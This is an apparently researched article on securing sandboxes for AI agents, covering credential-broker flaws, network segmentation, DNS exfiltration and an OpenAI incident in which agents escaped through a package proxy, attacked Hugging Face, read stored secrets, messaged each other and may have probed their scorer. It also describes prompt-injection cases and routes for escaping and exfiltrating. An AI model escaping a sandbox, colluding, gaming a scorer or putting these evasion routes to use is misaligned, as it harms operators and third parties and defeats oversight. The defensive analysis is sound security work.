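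Ghosh reports that Tracekit Box passed all 13 end-to-end checks, including one where the proxy supplied a secret to the correct host and blocked it in another header. Fuzzing found nine problems, which have all since been fixed. These are the developer's own tests of a first version, and Ghosh acknowledges that the system does not evaluate what an allowed host receives.

The real keys are on the same host as the virtual machine, and this version runs Firecracker without its jailer, so an attacker who escaped the virtual machine might be able to read every key the broker holds. If the broker ran on a separate machine, an attacker who controlled the sandbox machine could still send requests through it but could not simply read its keys. Anthropic describes a cloud arrangement in which a firewall lets the agent's containers contact only the proxy, and the operator routes sensitive access through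 the proxy where possible.

### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in microVMs on a developer's computer and uses a broker of this kind. A flaw in the product, CVE-2026-136998, let an attacker get the real keys without escaping the microVM. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) attributes the discovery to Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs.

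The flaw involved kits, which are packaged agent configurations that a developer can download from other people. A kit names the services whose keys it needs and the domains that should receive them. Version 0.43.0, released on 15 September 2026, added a consent system that asked the developer to approve the kit's request and recorded the approved domains. But the broker checked only that the developer had approved the service. It never read the recorded domains, so it sent the key to whatever domains the current version of the kit named.

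Kennedy approved a test kit whose only destination was Anthropic's interface, then replaced it under the same reference with a version that named his own test server. The next sandbox started without a new approval prompt, and the proxy sent a dummy key to that server unencrypted. The approval remained valid after he deleted the original sandbox. A malicious kit could also add its server to the network allowlist without an approval prompt, so the allowlist would not have stopped the leak.

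Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0 on 30 November, 76 days after introducing it. According to the Chinese news report *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务* from IT之家, the new version enforces approved destinations separately for API keys and for OAuth, a system of login tokens. It also treats an approval that lists no destinations as missing.

PCQuest lists 13 affected services, including OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and Google. Kennedy tested only Anthropic, but all 13 use the same code. Keys that developers store in the product are available to every sandbox on the computer by default, so a stolen key is likely to be the one they use for all their projects. A thief with a typical GitHub token could change the developer's repositories.

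Kennedy scores the flaw at 8.2. Under the newer version of CVSS, Kennedy scores it at 6.9 and Docker scores it at 5.6. They disagree about whether to count harm to the provider account that the key opens, and that harm is the main consequence for the key's owner. An operator who reserved the shortest patching deadline for sandbox escapes would have fixed this flaw later, even though it exposed what the broker was meant to protect.

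Nobody had reported an attack by 1 December, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because the product's log recorded such a connection as allowed and omitted the key. An operator can search the log for unfamiliar destinations and check the provider's billing records. Anyone who approved a third-party kit in an affected version and cannot rule out that the kit changed should replace the keys as well as upgrade.

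A kit reference that identified exact contents, such as a digest or a Git commit, would have prevented the silent replacement. According to Docker's release notes for version 0.51.0 (2026), the names of built-in agents now resolve by default to kits with the movable tag "latest". Docker publishes those kits itself, so an attacker would first have to compromise its registry account, but the developer still does not choose when the kit changes.

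Keys had entered Docker's sandboxes by simpler routes before. According to earlier notes from Docker (2026), version 0.37.0 introduced remote login to sandboxes on 24 July. Five days later, version 0.37.1 stopped those logins from copying variables such as the developer's OpenAI key into the sandbox by default. Version 0.38.0 stopped a similar exposure of login tokens from Claude's desktop app. In both cases a new feature had let credentials bypass the broker, so an operator should check after each upgrade that the sandbox contains only placeholders.

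### Too much access in hosted services

In a hosted sandbox, the provider chooses the host's role, and the customer mainly controls the credentials they supply. Daytona (2026) describes a flaw in its hosted service that exposed those credentials. When a customer sent a request to a sandbox, Daytona's proxy passed on the header containing the customer's credential, and code in the sandbox could capture it. Custom images that did not let the code become root were unaffected.

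The credential had every permission of the account that had launched the sandbox. A thief could use it to read and write files in the organisation's other sandboxes, and the activity would have looked normal in the audit log. Daytona received the report at 16:00 and had deployed a fix in its European and US regions by 20:44. The proxy now removes the header before the request reaches the sandbox. The fix does not narrow the account's permissions, but a customer can reduce the damage from a similar flaw by launching sandboxes from an account used for nothing else.

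Neither a broker nor a short-lived token helps when the agent has too much access. GitGuardian describes GitLost, a flaw in GitHub's hosted agent workflows that the security company Noma Labs disclosed in July. The affected workflow read public issues, which anyone can write, and could also read the organisation's private repositories. A specially written issue caused the agent to retrieve information from a private repository. GitHub's guardrails were supposed to block such a request but failed. The attack stole no key and used only permissions the agent already had. Removing the agent's access to private repositories would have prevented the leak, and a workflow that answers public issues may not need that access.

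## Segmenting the network around a sandbox

Narrow cloud permissions limit what an attacker can do with stolen machine credentials. But an attacker who has escaped the sandbox onto its host can also connect directly to other machines, and many internal databases and control panels accept any connection from inside the company's network. Segmentation divides the network into parts and restricts the traffic between them, so code on a sandbox machine can contact only the services it needs.

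### From the sandbox outwards

The innermost rule blocks all traffic in both directions, and the operator then adds exceptions. A list of blocked destinations would have the same weakness as Antigravity's Seatbelt profile, because it would allow any destination the operator forgot to include. Blocking incoming traffic also prevents one compromised sandbox from connecting to the next.

Podala Narasimha recommends different exceptions for the agent program and for the sandbox that runs its code. The agent can look up hostnames, contact the gateway that passes on its tool calls, and contact a short allowlist of outside hosts, usually only the model provider. It has no network path to the Kubernetes control interface. The code sandbox normally gets no outside access. If a task needs the internet, a person has to approve the access, and the traffic goes through a proxy that inspects it.

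An agent that uses a hosted model always needs network access to the model provider, even if all other connections are blocked. The agent may send the provider anything it reads, by design, so the operator can only limit how much sensitive data the agent reads.

The next layer is a separate subnet for the sandbox machines, which is a range of addresses with its own routing rules. It should have no route to production or to management services, such as the systems that deploy software. A mistake in a firewall rule then does less harm, because the network has no route for the packets that the rule wrongly allows. An operator might set the rules as follows.

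| Destination | Code in the sandbox | The host itself |
|---|---|---|
| egress proxy | allowed | allowed |
| image registry and log collector | refused | allowed |
| other sandbox machines | refused | refused |
| production databases | refused | no route |
| deployment and remote-login systems | refused | no route |
| the rest of the internet | only through the proxy | only through the proxy |

The host still has to receive jobs, which it can collect from a queue inside its own subnet. Kubernetes makes this separation harder, because every machine in a cluster has to contact the cluster's control interface. An operator can put the sandboxes in a separate cluster, so that the interface they can reach controls only that cluster.

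### Rules on the host and rules outside it

An operator can enforce these rules in the host's firewall, in the cloud provider's network, or in both. For example, both sets of rules could forbid code in a sandbox from connecting to a production database at 10.30.0.5.

While the code is still inside the sandbox, its packet goes to the host for forwarding. The host checks the destination against its firewall rules and discards the packet before it reaches the provider's network.

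Now suppose the code has escaped and has root on the host. It deletes the firewall rule and tries again, and this time the host sends the packet. The provider's network checks the packet against its own rules, which the host's root account cannot edit, and discards it.

| Where the attacker is | Rule only on the host | Rule only outside the host | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| inside the sandbox | host refuses | network refuses | host refuses |
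| root on the host | connection succeeds | network refuses | network refuses |

The outer rule still works after an escape only if the attacker cannot change it by other means. If the machine's cloud role can edit network rules, an attacker on the host can use the role to open a path. OpenAI's technical report describes a similar incident at the company on 19 July 2026, a few days after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Agents used cloud credentials they had obtained to create public load balancers, which direct outside traffic to internal machines. This potentially exposed a limited part of the company's research systems to the internet.

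Rules on the host are still useful because they can differ for each sandbox. Traffic from all the sandboxes on a machine often leaves under the host's single address, so rules outside the host have to allow whatever any of them needs. An attacker who escapes a sandbox then gets the combined access of every sandbox on that machine. Jobs with very different network needs or cloud permissions therefore belong on separate machines.

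Many Kubernetes network policies are enforced on the host, even though the operator writes them centrally. Cilium, the networking software in Podala Narasimha's example, enforces its policies through each machine's kernel. He assumes in his threat model that this kernel is trustworthy, so the policies can contain a hijacked agent but may not contain one that has escaped to the host. To protect against an escape, an operator also has to add rules in the provider's network.

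### Why address-based rules fail

Basic firewall rules match IP addresses, but operators identify outside services by name. A large service may use many addresses and change them without notice. An address-based rule then blocks the service at its new address and can still permit the old one, which the provider may have given to another customer. Allowing the provider's whole address range keeps the service reachable, but it also permits any server an attacker rents in that range.

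A name-based rule has to connect names to addresses as they change, which usually works like this:

1. A program asks for the address of a service.
2. The networking software intercepts the lookup and compares the name with the allowlist.
3. If the name is on the list, the software permits connections to the addresses in the answer for a limited time.

The software therefore has to handle every lookup. If a program gets an address another way, the software has no record of it and refuses the connection. Several websites can also share one address, so allowing one site by name may also allow connections to the others.

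Podala Narasimha compares the requirements on the three main managed Kubernetes services as of late 2026.

| Service | What name-based rules require | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon EKS | Cilium, or a proxy that all traffic has to use | Amazon's own network plugin cannot match names |
| Azure AKS | a paid add-on and Cilium-based networking | possible slowdown above about 1,000 requests per second per pod |
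| Google GKE | Google's Dataplane V2 networking | 50 addresses for each name |

All three providers also offer private connections to their model services, so the allowlist can contain a private address instead of a public one.

A simpler arrangement uses a proxy. The provider's network lets sandbox machines contact only the proxy, whose address the operator controls, and the proxy checks the names they request. If the proxy runs on a different machine, escaping the sandbox does not remove either rule. The proxy must interpret each name exactly as the system making the connection does, which Claude Code's filter failed to do.

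### Name lookups as a channel

A sandbox can leak data just by looking up a name. The Domain Name System (DNS) passes a query from server to server until it reaches one that can answer, and the owner of a domain can run the server that answers for it. The owner can therefore receive data in the name being looked up, and send data back in the answer, even if the sandbox never connects to anything in that domain.

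Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter, a hosted service that runs code for agents in Firecracker microVMs, had this weakness. It offers a public mode, a sandbox mode and a VPC mode, which places the sandbox in a private network that the customer controls. BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter's 'Sandbox' mode allows DNS queries* (2026) reports that Amazon originally described sandbox mode as "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust, a security company, found that code in this mode could still look up public domain names, and it used the lookups to send commands in and get data out. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 found the same channel and reported it to Amazon in November 2025.

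Neither finding involved an escape from the microVM. The amount of data that could leak depended mainly on the cloud role the customer had given the interpreter. According to BeyondTrust, the default role in Amazon's starter toolkit could read every storage bucket and every stored secret in the account.

BeyondTrust reported the problem on 1 September 2025. Amazon deployed a fix two months later but then withdrew it, and in December decided to change the documentation instead. When BeyondTrust published its findings in March 2026, Amazon said the service worked as intended, because sandbox mode gives access to Amazon's S3 storage and S3 needs name lookups. It advised customers who wanted complete isolation to use VPC mode. Unit 42 adds that these customers can restrict lookups with Amazon's Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall. They have to configure this firewall as well as change the mode.

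Amazon's explanation justifies only some lookups. Code that uses S3 has to look up S3's addresses, but Unit 42 also got an answer for a public website unrelated to Amazon. An operator who read "no external access" could reasonably have expected that lookup to fail. Amazon closed the channel on 15 April 2026, and according to BeyondTrust's updated account, data can no longer leave this way.

Tracking advisories would have helped little in the meantime. The Hacker News reported that the problem had a severity score of 7.5 but no CVE. Customers of a hosted service also have no version to pin or upgrade. A refusal test that looked up an outside domain name would have revealed the problem.

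Operators who build their own sandboxes can avoid the problem by giving the code no name server. The code instead sends the name to the egress proxy, which should look it up only after finding it on the allowlist. Otherwise, the query leaves the network before the proxy has checked the name. If some programs need to look up names themselves, an internal name server can answer for the permitted names and refuse the rest. Podala Narasimha's example policy for agents limits which hosts they can connect to but lets them look up any name, so an operator who copied it would leave this channel open.

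### The package proxy at OpenAI

An allowlist can also fail because of a flaw in a service it permits. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran in sandboxes with no direct internet access. They needed to install software packages, so OpenAI let them contact an internal package proxy, a server that fetched packages from public collections and kept copies. The proxy had flaws that its maker did not know about, and agents used them to reach the internet.

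The network rules outside the sandbox seem to have worked as designed. OpenAI reports that on 9 July an agent obtained root on the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox and tried to contact the internet. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection, which suggests that the controls were outside that machine. The agent then reached the internet through the package proxy, which was allowed to make connections that the sandbox could not.

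Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and obtained root on at least one. They gained administrator-level access to one Kubernetes cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used a customer's application at the cloud company Modal and somebody's account at another storage service. On 19 July, agents gained control of the machine running OpenAI's own package proxy and moved from there into connected systems, where they read 956 stored secrets.

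The proxy also connected sandboxes that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reviewed the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package proxy, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. As the reviewers understand it, the proxy's developers had not designed it to prevent its users from communicating. Blocking direct connections between sandboxes is therefore not enough to isolate them if they can all write to the same server.

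This review only partly checks OpenAI's account, because Wijk and colleagues used records that OpenAI supplied, relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and did not set out to verify OpenAI's report. The two accounts differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Both agree that the agents got out through the package proxy.

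GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) concludes that a sandbox gains the reach of any permitted service that an agent inside it can take over. If a permitted package proxy can contact the whole internet, so can anyone who controls it, even though the operator may think of the proxy as a single destination.

Pinning the proxy's version would not have prevented this, because nobody had disclosed the flaws and no fixed version existed. Fixing the flaws one at a time did not work either. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over the proxy. It rebuilt the proxy and blocked the route they had used. The rebuilt proxy came online early on 6 July, and within 47 hours agents had reached the internet again through a different unknown flaw.

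Agents replaced a trusted container image in the proxy's store with their own, although OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran it. A machine that pinned the original image by digest would probably have rejected the replacement.

OpenAI's tests were unusual because the agents were working on hacking tasks, some of which may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes the models as operating under reduced safeguards. In later experiments, the instructions and software from OpenAI's products made agents more than a hundred times less likely to attack the infrastructure around them, so an ordinary coding agent is much less likely to do this on its own. But that figure does not apply to a human attacker who already controls code in the sandbox and could attack a permitted service in the same way.

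### Limiting what a permitted service can do

The most direct remedy is to let the package proxy contact only the registries it serves, as GitLab recommends. As with the sandbox, this rule should be enforced outside the machine it restricts, because otherwise an attacker who takes over the proxy can remove it. Some risk remains, since anyone can publish a package on a public registry, and an attacker might use one to pass data.

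The operator can also block the proxy's administrative functions. A sandbox only needs to download files and does not need to change settings, create accounts or renew access tokens. A simple filter in front of the proxy can allow download requests and refuse the rest. The filter would not stop attacks on a flaw in the download code, but it would keep the attacker from reaching much of the proxy's other software. Giving each sandbox its own read-only credential would also help. OpenAI's sandboxes had shared a credential, and agents used it to write messages for each other.

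Package downloads follow a regular pattern, so unusual traffic should be fairly easy to recognise. GitLab suggests alerts for connections that stay open, large amounts of outgoing data, repeated requests for packages that do not exist, and any use of an administrative function.

Alerts are useful only if somebody acts on them. The timeline in OpenAI's technical report shows that agents first reached the internet through the proxy on 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and that an internal team noticed forbidden internet access at about that time. GitLab, writing two weeks before the report, had described an escape within an hour. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the proxy to communicate and to reach other systems, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs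 weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. For its most serious alerts about model behaviour, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

A fixed package mirror removes the need for an internet connection. The operator chooses a set of packages, checks their hashes and copies them to a read-only server, and a separate machine adds new packages on a schedule. Since the server never fetches anything, the operator can block all its outgoing connections. An attacker who took over the server could read the packages and perhaps alter them, but a lockfile with hashes would detect any changes. The mirror needs regular updates, or agents will keep installing old packages with published flaws.

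OpenAI removed the package proxy from this research environment. It is also restricting outgoing traffic to approved destinations and putting high-risk code behind two independent layers of network rules, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Segmentation depends on enforcement software that can have unknown flaws, but each permitted service an operator removes leaves one fewer program to attack.

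### What agents lose without the web

Strict network rules make some work impossible. An agent may need current documentation, a package that the mirror lacks, or a website the user asked about. If the network blocks access, the agent might fail or give an outdated answer without saying so.

A blocked connection can also encourage an agent to try to get around the restriction. In May, one of OpenAI's agents received a spreadsheet task with links to online files that it could not open. This made the task unintentionally impossible, and the agent kept looking for a solution until it tried to break into the package proxy. Operators should check that the network rules allow an agent to finish its task, and should let it stop and report a missing file without penalty.

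Some agents can use stored copies of web pages, which are safer because a request for a live page can carry data to the site's owner. OpenAI now limits high-risk workloads to a cached web service, and allows that only where a specific workflow needs it. Other research workloads can fetch live pages through the service if OpenAI approves each case. The service should also refuse requests that change anything. In May, OpenAI's agents used an earlier version of the service to create a repository on Hugging Face with login tokens they had found online.

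For agents that need the live web, Podala Narasimha suggests considering what else they can do. He adopts the view that serious harm usually requires an agent to combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent that researches public websites could therefore have broad web access in a sandbox without private files or valuable credentials. Another agent could work on private files with no outside access except to its model provider. If a task needs both the web and private files, a person can approve what passes between the two sandboxes, although this takes time and the reviewer may miss something.

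## How the layers work together when one of them fails

An up-to-date engine, a narrow cloud role and strict network rules act at different stages of an attack. When a critical escape flaw in the engine becomes public, the operator has to rely on the cloud role and network rules until the fix is running.

### A critical escape, day by day

In this invented example, a company runs agents that analyse documents for 400 customers. Each job runs in a microVM on one of 20 cloud machines, and the company has pinned the microVM engine at version 4.2.0. At 16:00 on a Monday, the engine's maintainers publish an advisory for a flaw that lets root in the guest take over the host. Version 4.2.1 fixes it.

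The company could have set up its machines in two ways. In the open setup, the machines' cloud role can read all the company's storage and stored secrets, and their network reaches the production database and the deployment system. In the limited setup, the role can read only a folder holding the documents of the 12 customers whose jobs are running. The machines also have their own cloud account and subnet, and a broker on a separate machine holds the model provider's key.

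Nobody at the company sees the advisory on Monday, although attackers may. On Tuesday morning a release feed raises an alert. The inventory lists 4.2.0 on every machine and the agents have root in their guests, so the team treats the flaw as reachable and sets a deadline of Friday morning. Four of the 12 customers have jobs that read documents from strangers. The team suspends those jobs and moves the documents out of the machines' folder.

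On Wednesday the team runs the shortened test. The refusal tests pass and 40 ordinary jobs succeed, but the new version cannot restore sessions saved by the old one. The team decides to keep users' files and discard the saved memory. At noon on Thursday it moves the pin to the new version, and new sandboxes start on fresh machines. Sessions can last 12 hours, so the last session on the old version ends at midnight.

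| Time | What the team has done | What an escaped attacker can reach in the open setup | What an escaped attacker can reach in the limited setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday evening | nothing yet | all 400 customers' files, stored secrets, production database, deployment system | 12 customers' documents, other sandboxes on the machine, requests through the broker |
| Tuesday | suspended the riskiest jobs | the same | 8 customers' documents, otherwise the same |
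| Wednesday | tested version 4.2.1 | the same | the same as on Tuesday |
| Thursday afternoon | moved the pin | the same, from machines with old sessions | the same as on Tuesday, from machines with old sessions |
| Friday | deleted the old machines | nothing new through this flaw, but stolen secrets still work | nothing new through this flaw, but the attacker keeps any copied documents |

The exposure window is 80 hours in both setups, because the cloud role and the network rules do not help the team find the advisory, test the release or move the pin. They could even lengthen the window if the team took them as a reason to postpone the upgrade.

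The setup affects how much of the service the team can safely keep running. In the open setup, one escape could expose every customer, so stopping all jobs on Tuesday would have been the safer choice. In the limited setup, suspending only the riskiest jobs is more reasonable.

The limits can also make an attack easier to detect. If an escaped attacker tries to contact the production database in the limited setup, the cloud provider's network refuses the connection and can log the attempt. In the open setup, the connection succeeds and may look like ordinary traffic. Podala Narasimha similarly treats a burst of refused tool calls as a strong sign that somebody is attacking an agent.

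His design includes a kill switch that revokes the agent's identity, stops the agent, cuts off its network and ends its sessions at the gateway. He argues that revoking the identity is enough because the agent can act only through the gateway. This no longer holds after an escape, when the team would also have to revoke the machine's cloud credentials and every token on it.

### Why the layers' failure rates do not simply multiply

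People often argue for layers by multiplying their failure rates. Suppose that in a given attack the engine fails with a probability of 5 per cent, the identity limits with 10 per cent and the network limits with 10 per cent. These numbers are also invented. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0005

or 0.05 per cent, which is one attack in 2,000.

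Now suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance of a common cause, a single fault that defeats all three layers together. The probability becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.0105

or about 1.05 per cent, 21 times as high. Nearly all of the remaining risk now comes from the common cause. Making the engine ten times as reliable would lower the total only to about 1.005 per cent. A fourth layer that fails 10 per cent of the time would have the same small effect if the common cause could defeat it too. Reducing the common cause to 0.1 per cent would bring the total down to 0.15 per cent.

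The layers can also fail together even if they share no fault, because attackers differ in skill. Suppose one attack in ten comes from an expert, and the layers fail against experts 32, 55 and 55 per cent of the time, but against everyone else only 2, 5 and 5 per cent of the time. The average failure rates are still 5, 10 and 10 per cent, but all three layers now fail in about 0.97 per cent of attacks. An attacker who has got through the engine is probably an expert, and is therefore more likely than the average attacker to get through the other two layers.

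Operators seldom know the real values, so this arithmetic is a poor way to estimate risk. It is more useful for deciding what to improve, and it suggests looking for causes of failure that the layers share before adding more layers.

### Where common causes come from

A shared kernel is the most familiar reason that sandbox layers fail together. OpenShell, the NVIDIA runtime that NemoClaw depends on, restricts an agent's file access, system calls and network traffic, but Red Hat points out that all three restrictions rely on the kernel the agent uses. OpenShell's network proxy and the supervisor that controls it also share that kernel, so a kernel flaw might let an attacker corrupt the software that enforces the rules.

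If a single administrator's login can edit the cloud role, the network rules and the version pin, whoever steals it can undo all three. Podala Narasimha has the platform team own the link between an agent's Kubernetes account and its cloud role, so that an agent cannot widen its permissions by editing its own settings. Someone with the platform team's login could still change that link.

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) presents a four-layer design for nine agents at a healthcare technology company, where an auditing agent checks the rest for exposed keys and inconsistent settings. The network rules let this auditor contact every machine in the fleet and the cloud metadata service. Maiti places separate constraints on the auditor. It needs them because an attacker who took it over could try to reach all the other agents.

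When one product supplies several layers, a bad update from its vendor can make them fail together. In the Docker Sandboxes flaw, a malicious update to a kit could defeat two protections at once by redirecting a developer's key and adding the attacker's server to the network allowlist. Buying the layers from different vendors reduces this risk, but the operator then has more advisories to follow.

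Some designs use one proxy both to filter traffic and to hold keys. In Maiti's design, a helper container beside each agent acts as its credential broker and checks the destinations of its traffic. This solves a real problem, since an audit had found 12 keys in one agent's shell settings. But a flaw in the helper could both expose the keys and disable the destination check. The agent contacts the helper through a local address, which suggests both containers are in the same Kubernetes pod. gVisor normally runs a pod's containers under one Sentry, so an attacker who took over the Sentry might get the keys without reaching the host.

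Maiti adds a separate Kubernetes network policy that limits where the pod can connect, so a compromised helper could send keys only to permitted destinations. These include GitHub for some agents and Slack and Telegram for others. An attacker can open an account on any of these services and receive the keys there. OpenAI's package proxy was a similar weak point because it was the sandboxes' route out and also let agents leave messages for each other.

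### Patching and hardening are separate properties

An operator waiting for a fix may want to add protection around the engine. Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined whether the five products in their study allow this for seven Linux protections: system-call filters, AppArmor, SELinux, user namespaces, reduced root privileges, a ban on gaining new privileges, and a cap on the number of processes. They could not assess SELinux because their test machine used AppArmor, so each row below covers the other six.

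| Product | On by default | Operator can add | Blocked unless someone changes the source code | Engine fixes in the default version, 21 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | 4 | 1 | 1 | current |
| E2B, self-hosted | 2 | 4 | 0 | at least one missing |
| Arrakis | 1 | 5 | 0 | two missing |
| microsandbox | 0 | 6 | 0 | current, with no published flaws |
| Daytona | 1 | 0 | 5 | current |

Daytona's default installation had every recent runc fix, but the product blocks five of the seven protections. It blocks four by using Docker's privileged mode and the fifth, the cap on processes, by offering no setting for it. Arrakis is nearly the opposite. It blocks none of the protections and has a working system-call filter, but its pinned version had not changed since February 2025.

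Being able to add other protections matters most between the publication of an advisory and the upgrade. A user namespace prevented the dangerous write in two of the three runc flaws of November 2025, so on most container hosts an operator could have used one while testing the fix. Daytona's privileged mode rules out user namespaces, so its operators depend on the patch. An Arrakis operator has more options while waiting, such as adding restrictions around the engine, but these do not fix the flaw in the engine itself.

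The two weaknesses also take different amounts of work to fix. Moving Arrakis's pin means editing one line, although a jump across several major versions would need testing. Removing privileged mode from Daytona would take more work because other parts of the product rely on it. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the cap on processes would need only a new field in Daytona's settings and one line of code to apply it.

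The number of protections on by default is a poor basis for comparing different kinds of engine, because gVisor's four are part of how the Sentry isolates code, while E2B's two are additions to a virtual machine. The column for protections an operator can add is less certain than the others, because Andronchik and Lokhmakov inferred it from source code. They did not check that each product still works with these protections added, and they expect user namespaces to break some microVM engines, which need privileged access to KVM. They also did not test whether any of the protections stops an attack.

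### Three published designs

Designers of layered sandboxes have to decide which parts they expect an attacker to control. Red Hat combines OpenShell with OpenShift sandboxed containers, which give each Kubernetes pod its own virtual machine and kernel. The virtual machine protects the host from kernel attacks, which OpenShell cannot withstand, but only OpenShell filters traffic.

Red Hat tested this with three pods running the same coding agent. One had only the virtual machine, one had only OpenShell and one had both. The first attack was an attempt to send data to an outside server. The testers ran it directly, so the model could not refuse. The second used CVE-2026-31431, the kernel flaw in Linux's encryption code, to alter a file shared with other containers on the machine.

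| Attack | Virtual machine only | OpenShell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| sending data out | succeeded | blocked | blocked |
| altering a shared file through the kernel flaw | blocked | succeeded | blocked |

This is direct evidence that the two layers stop different attacks. Red Hat labels the successful kernel attack "host compromised", although the check it describes showed only that another pod on the same machine read the altered file.

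The test did not try both steps in sequence. In the combined pod, OpenShell and the agent still share the guest's kernel. An attacker who found a suitable flaw in that kernel could disable OpenShell's filter and then send data out, and the virtual machine would let the traffic pass. CVE-2026-31431 did not work in that pod, but another kernel flaw might. A network rule enforced outside the virtual machine would close this gap. Red Hat also sells OpenShift, so an outside team's test of the combined attack would be more convincing than a repeat of the two separate attacks.

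Podala Narasimha's Kubernetes architecture uses seven technical layers to contain a hijacked agent, and relies on the machine underneath being secure. Its evaluation consists of four attacks worked through on paper and a table matching ten threats to the layers, with no measurements.

In one example, an attacker plants a log line with an instruction to shut down a production service. The agent that reads logs passes the line on only as quoted data. If the planning agent follows the instruction anyway, the gateway blocks the command, and if the gateway is misconfigured, the cluster's own rules block it. These checks run in different programs, so they plausibly fail independently.

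Podala Narasimha's case that the layers are independent is weaker against a sandbox escape. The table lists the isolation engine and a monitoring tool, Tetragon, as the two main defences. Tetragon works through the host's kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel can disable it. If the sandbox is a microVM, Tetragon may not detect which files the code opens, because the guest's kernel looks up the names. He proposes an experiment that would expose such problems by switching off the layers above each control and checking that the control still prevents the harm by itself. Operators could run it on their own systems with harmless refusal tests.

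*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) is designed to withstand a much stronger attacker, who controls the agent's whole virtual machine, including its kernel, and may have the host's help. It uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, a processor feature that keeps a virtual machine's memory private even from the host. The agent runs in one protected virtual machine, and a second, the Airlock VM, handles all the agent's file and network requests, holds its keys and records what it does.

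An attacker who escapes to the host therefore gets neither the keys nor control of the filter, as long as the hardware, its firmware and the Airlock VM are sound. The Airlock VM is a common cause of failure, because whoever takes it over has the keys and controls the filter. Abdollahi and colleagues protect the log from that failure by copying its records to an outside ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. An attacker could falsify later records but not those already copied.

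Abdollahi and colleagues measured the system's speed but did not attack it. No commercial processor with the Arm feature was available, so they imitated the feature in software on a development board. Across 12 tasks, each run six times, the average time rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or 7 per cent. Local work took 33 per cent longer, but most of the remaining time was spent waiting for the model. The outside ledger added another 4 per cent, mainly because each new encrypted web connection waits until its record has arrived. This slowdown seems acceptable for agents that spend most of their time waiting for a model, but the figures may differ on real hardware.

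| Design | What it assumes an attacker may control | What it has to trust | What its designers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Hat | the agent and the commands it runs | the virtual machine boundary, and the guest's kernel for network filtering | two attacks on three pods |
| Podala Narasimha | the agent | the machine's kernel, the isolation engine, the gateway and the control plane | nothing measured |
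| Abdollahi and colleagues | the agent's virtual machine and the host | Arm's hardware and firmware, and the Airlock VM | speed on a prototype |

None of the three prevents an agent from misusing a service it may contact. Abdollahi and colleagues explicitly exclude this. If their policy had permitted a package proxy like OpenAI's, an agent could still have attacked it through the approved connection.

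### Whether design matters more than patching

In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software company Coder argues that the OpenAI escape is stronger evidence of poorly built sandboxes than of dangerous models. He writes that a properly configured sandbox would have led to a very different result. The incident and Claude Cowork's shared disk both give his argument some support, because patching promptly would not have solved either problem. However, he also says that public accounts left out most of the details needed to assess OpenAI's sandbox, so it is hard to know how much a better one would have helped.

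The chief executive recommends the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, which rates the strength of seven layers from 0 to 4. According to TechRadar, a microVM is an example of the top score, so a microVM with a published escape flaw could score as well as a patched one. When products are used together, the scheme takes the highest score in each layer, without accounting for the fact that a single flaw can weaken several layers. For example, OpenShell inside a virtual machine would keep its full network score even though a flaw in the guest's kernel could disable its filter. He notes that the scheme does not cover steps taken after containment fails, such as shutting agents down and replacing credentials.

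There is also a strong case for upgrading promptly, because a published flaw attracts attackers who could never have found it themselves. The identity and network limits are also software and settings, and some of them have failed too, including Claude Code's network filter and Docker's broker.

In an invented example, a known flaw gives attackers a 0.2 per cent chance of escaping the sandbox on each day it remains unpatched. An escape costs £1 million without limits and £20,000 with them. The expected loss is the chance of an escape before the flaw is patched, multiplied by the cost of an escape.

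| Identity and network limits | Fix installed after 4 days | Fix installed after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| none | £8,000 | £165,000 |
| always work | £160 | £3,300 |
| fail in 5% of escapes | £550 | £11,400 |

If the limits always work, an operator who has them but patches slowly loses less than one who patches quickly without them. If the limits fail in more than about 3 per cent of escapes, the operator who patches quickly loses less. Whether design matters more than patching therefore depends on how reliable the limits are, which has not been measured for any of the three designs. The daily chance of an attack would also probably rise as exploits spread, which strengthens the case for patching early.

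A team can often install a fix within two days of reading an advisory, but it is unlikely to move its sandboxes to a separate account and subnet in that time. Such limits reduce the harm from a flaw only if they are in place before the flaw becomes public.
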